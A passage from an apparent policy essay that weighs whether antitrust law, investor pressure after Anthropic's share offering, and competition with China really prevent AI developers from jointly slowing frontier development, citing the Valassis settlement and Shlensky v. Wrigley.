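The riskiest thing for them to say may be that they will slow down if their competitors do. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two companies that printed coupon inserts for American newspapers, told investors on a public call that the company would stop fighting for market share if its rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. An AI chief executive who offers to slow down on the same condition is making a similar offer about speed instead of price. She would have a better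 defence, since she wants time for safety work rather than higher profits, but her lawyers would still have reason to worry.

Companies can reduce the antitrust uncertainty by submitting a joint plan to the Justice Department, which will tell them in advance whether it would challenge the plan. A developer that blames antitrust law for the lack of an agreement should be able to produce the plan it submitted or explain why it never wrote one.

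The companies did not create this limit, and the administration could do much to relax it. An adviser who tells them to slow down separately but opposes letting them do it together rules out the arrangement most likely to work in an assurance game. Sacks may be right to distrust the companies, but a government worried about a cartel could set limits on development itself, so that no company would need a waiver.

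### Investors and the share offering

Pressure from investors is different, because the companies sought out investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount in any such offering. Anthropic can reply that nobody can train frontier models without that much money, but then its need for investors follows from its decision to compete at the frontier, and that need isn't a separate reason why Anthropic had no choice.

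The law gives directors more freedom than they sometimes suggest. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball club sued because its president refused to install lights for night games, although every other major-league team played at night and drew larger crowds by doing so. The president thought night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case on the ground that judges do not overrule honest business decisions merely because competitors have decided otherwise. Anthropic's directors have even more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation, which means they must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

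Besides suing, shareholders can sell, which makes it harder for a company to raise more money and to pay its staff in shares. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long the companies' pauses would last. In the first test of that pressure, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. They had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

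The shares may have risen that day for other reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors like delays. Investors may also have judged, as the forecasters did, that this delay would make little difference. Announcing it before the offering would have been a harder test, because a lower share price then would have cost the company billions. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale, and nothing that happened in November shows he was wrong. Anyone who expects to need the freedom to stop should be wary of taking on thousands of new shareholders who bought in expecting growth.

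### What China explains

Competition from China, which no AI company chose, is the most serious of the limits because American law cannot bind companies there. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

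Rivalry with China might excuse a company that refuses to stop for two years, but it does not excuse one that refuses to spend another month on testing. If the lead over Chinese models is six months, a six-week delay uses up less than a quarter of it even if all other work stops, and the 2 to 3 days in Lifland's estimate hardly reduce it.

Competition with China doesn't explain why American companies race each other. Coxon resigned over the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies with offices in the same city. If the aim were only to keep ahead of China, it would matter little which of them released a model first, and both could slow down by the same amount without either falling behind the other.

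Americans also have some influence over whether an understanding with China is possible. Kratsios said in the same interview that talks about avoiding shared risks could be productive, and Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of a limit on training, but such contact could build the trust needed in an assurance game. Executives who cite China as the reason they cannot slow down have a particular duty not to lobby against such contacts, and to tell the government plainly that they would accept the limits an agreement might bring.
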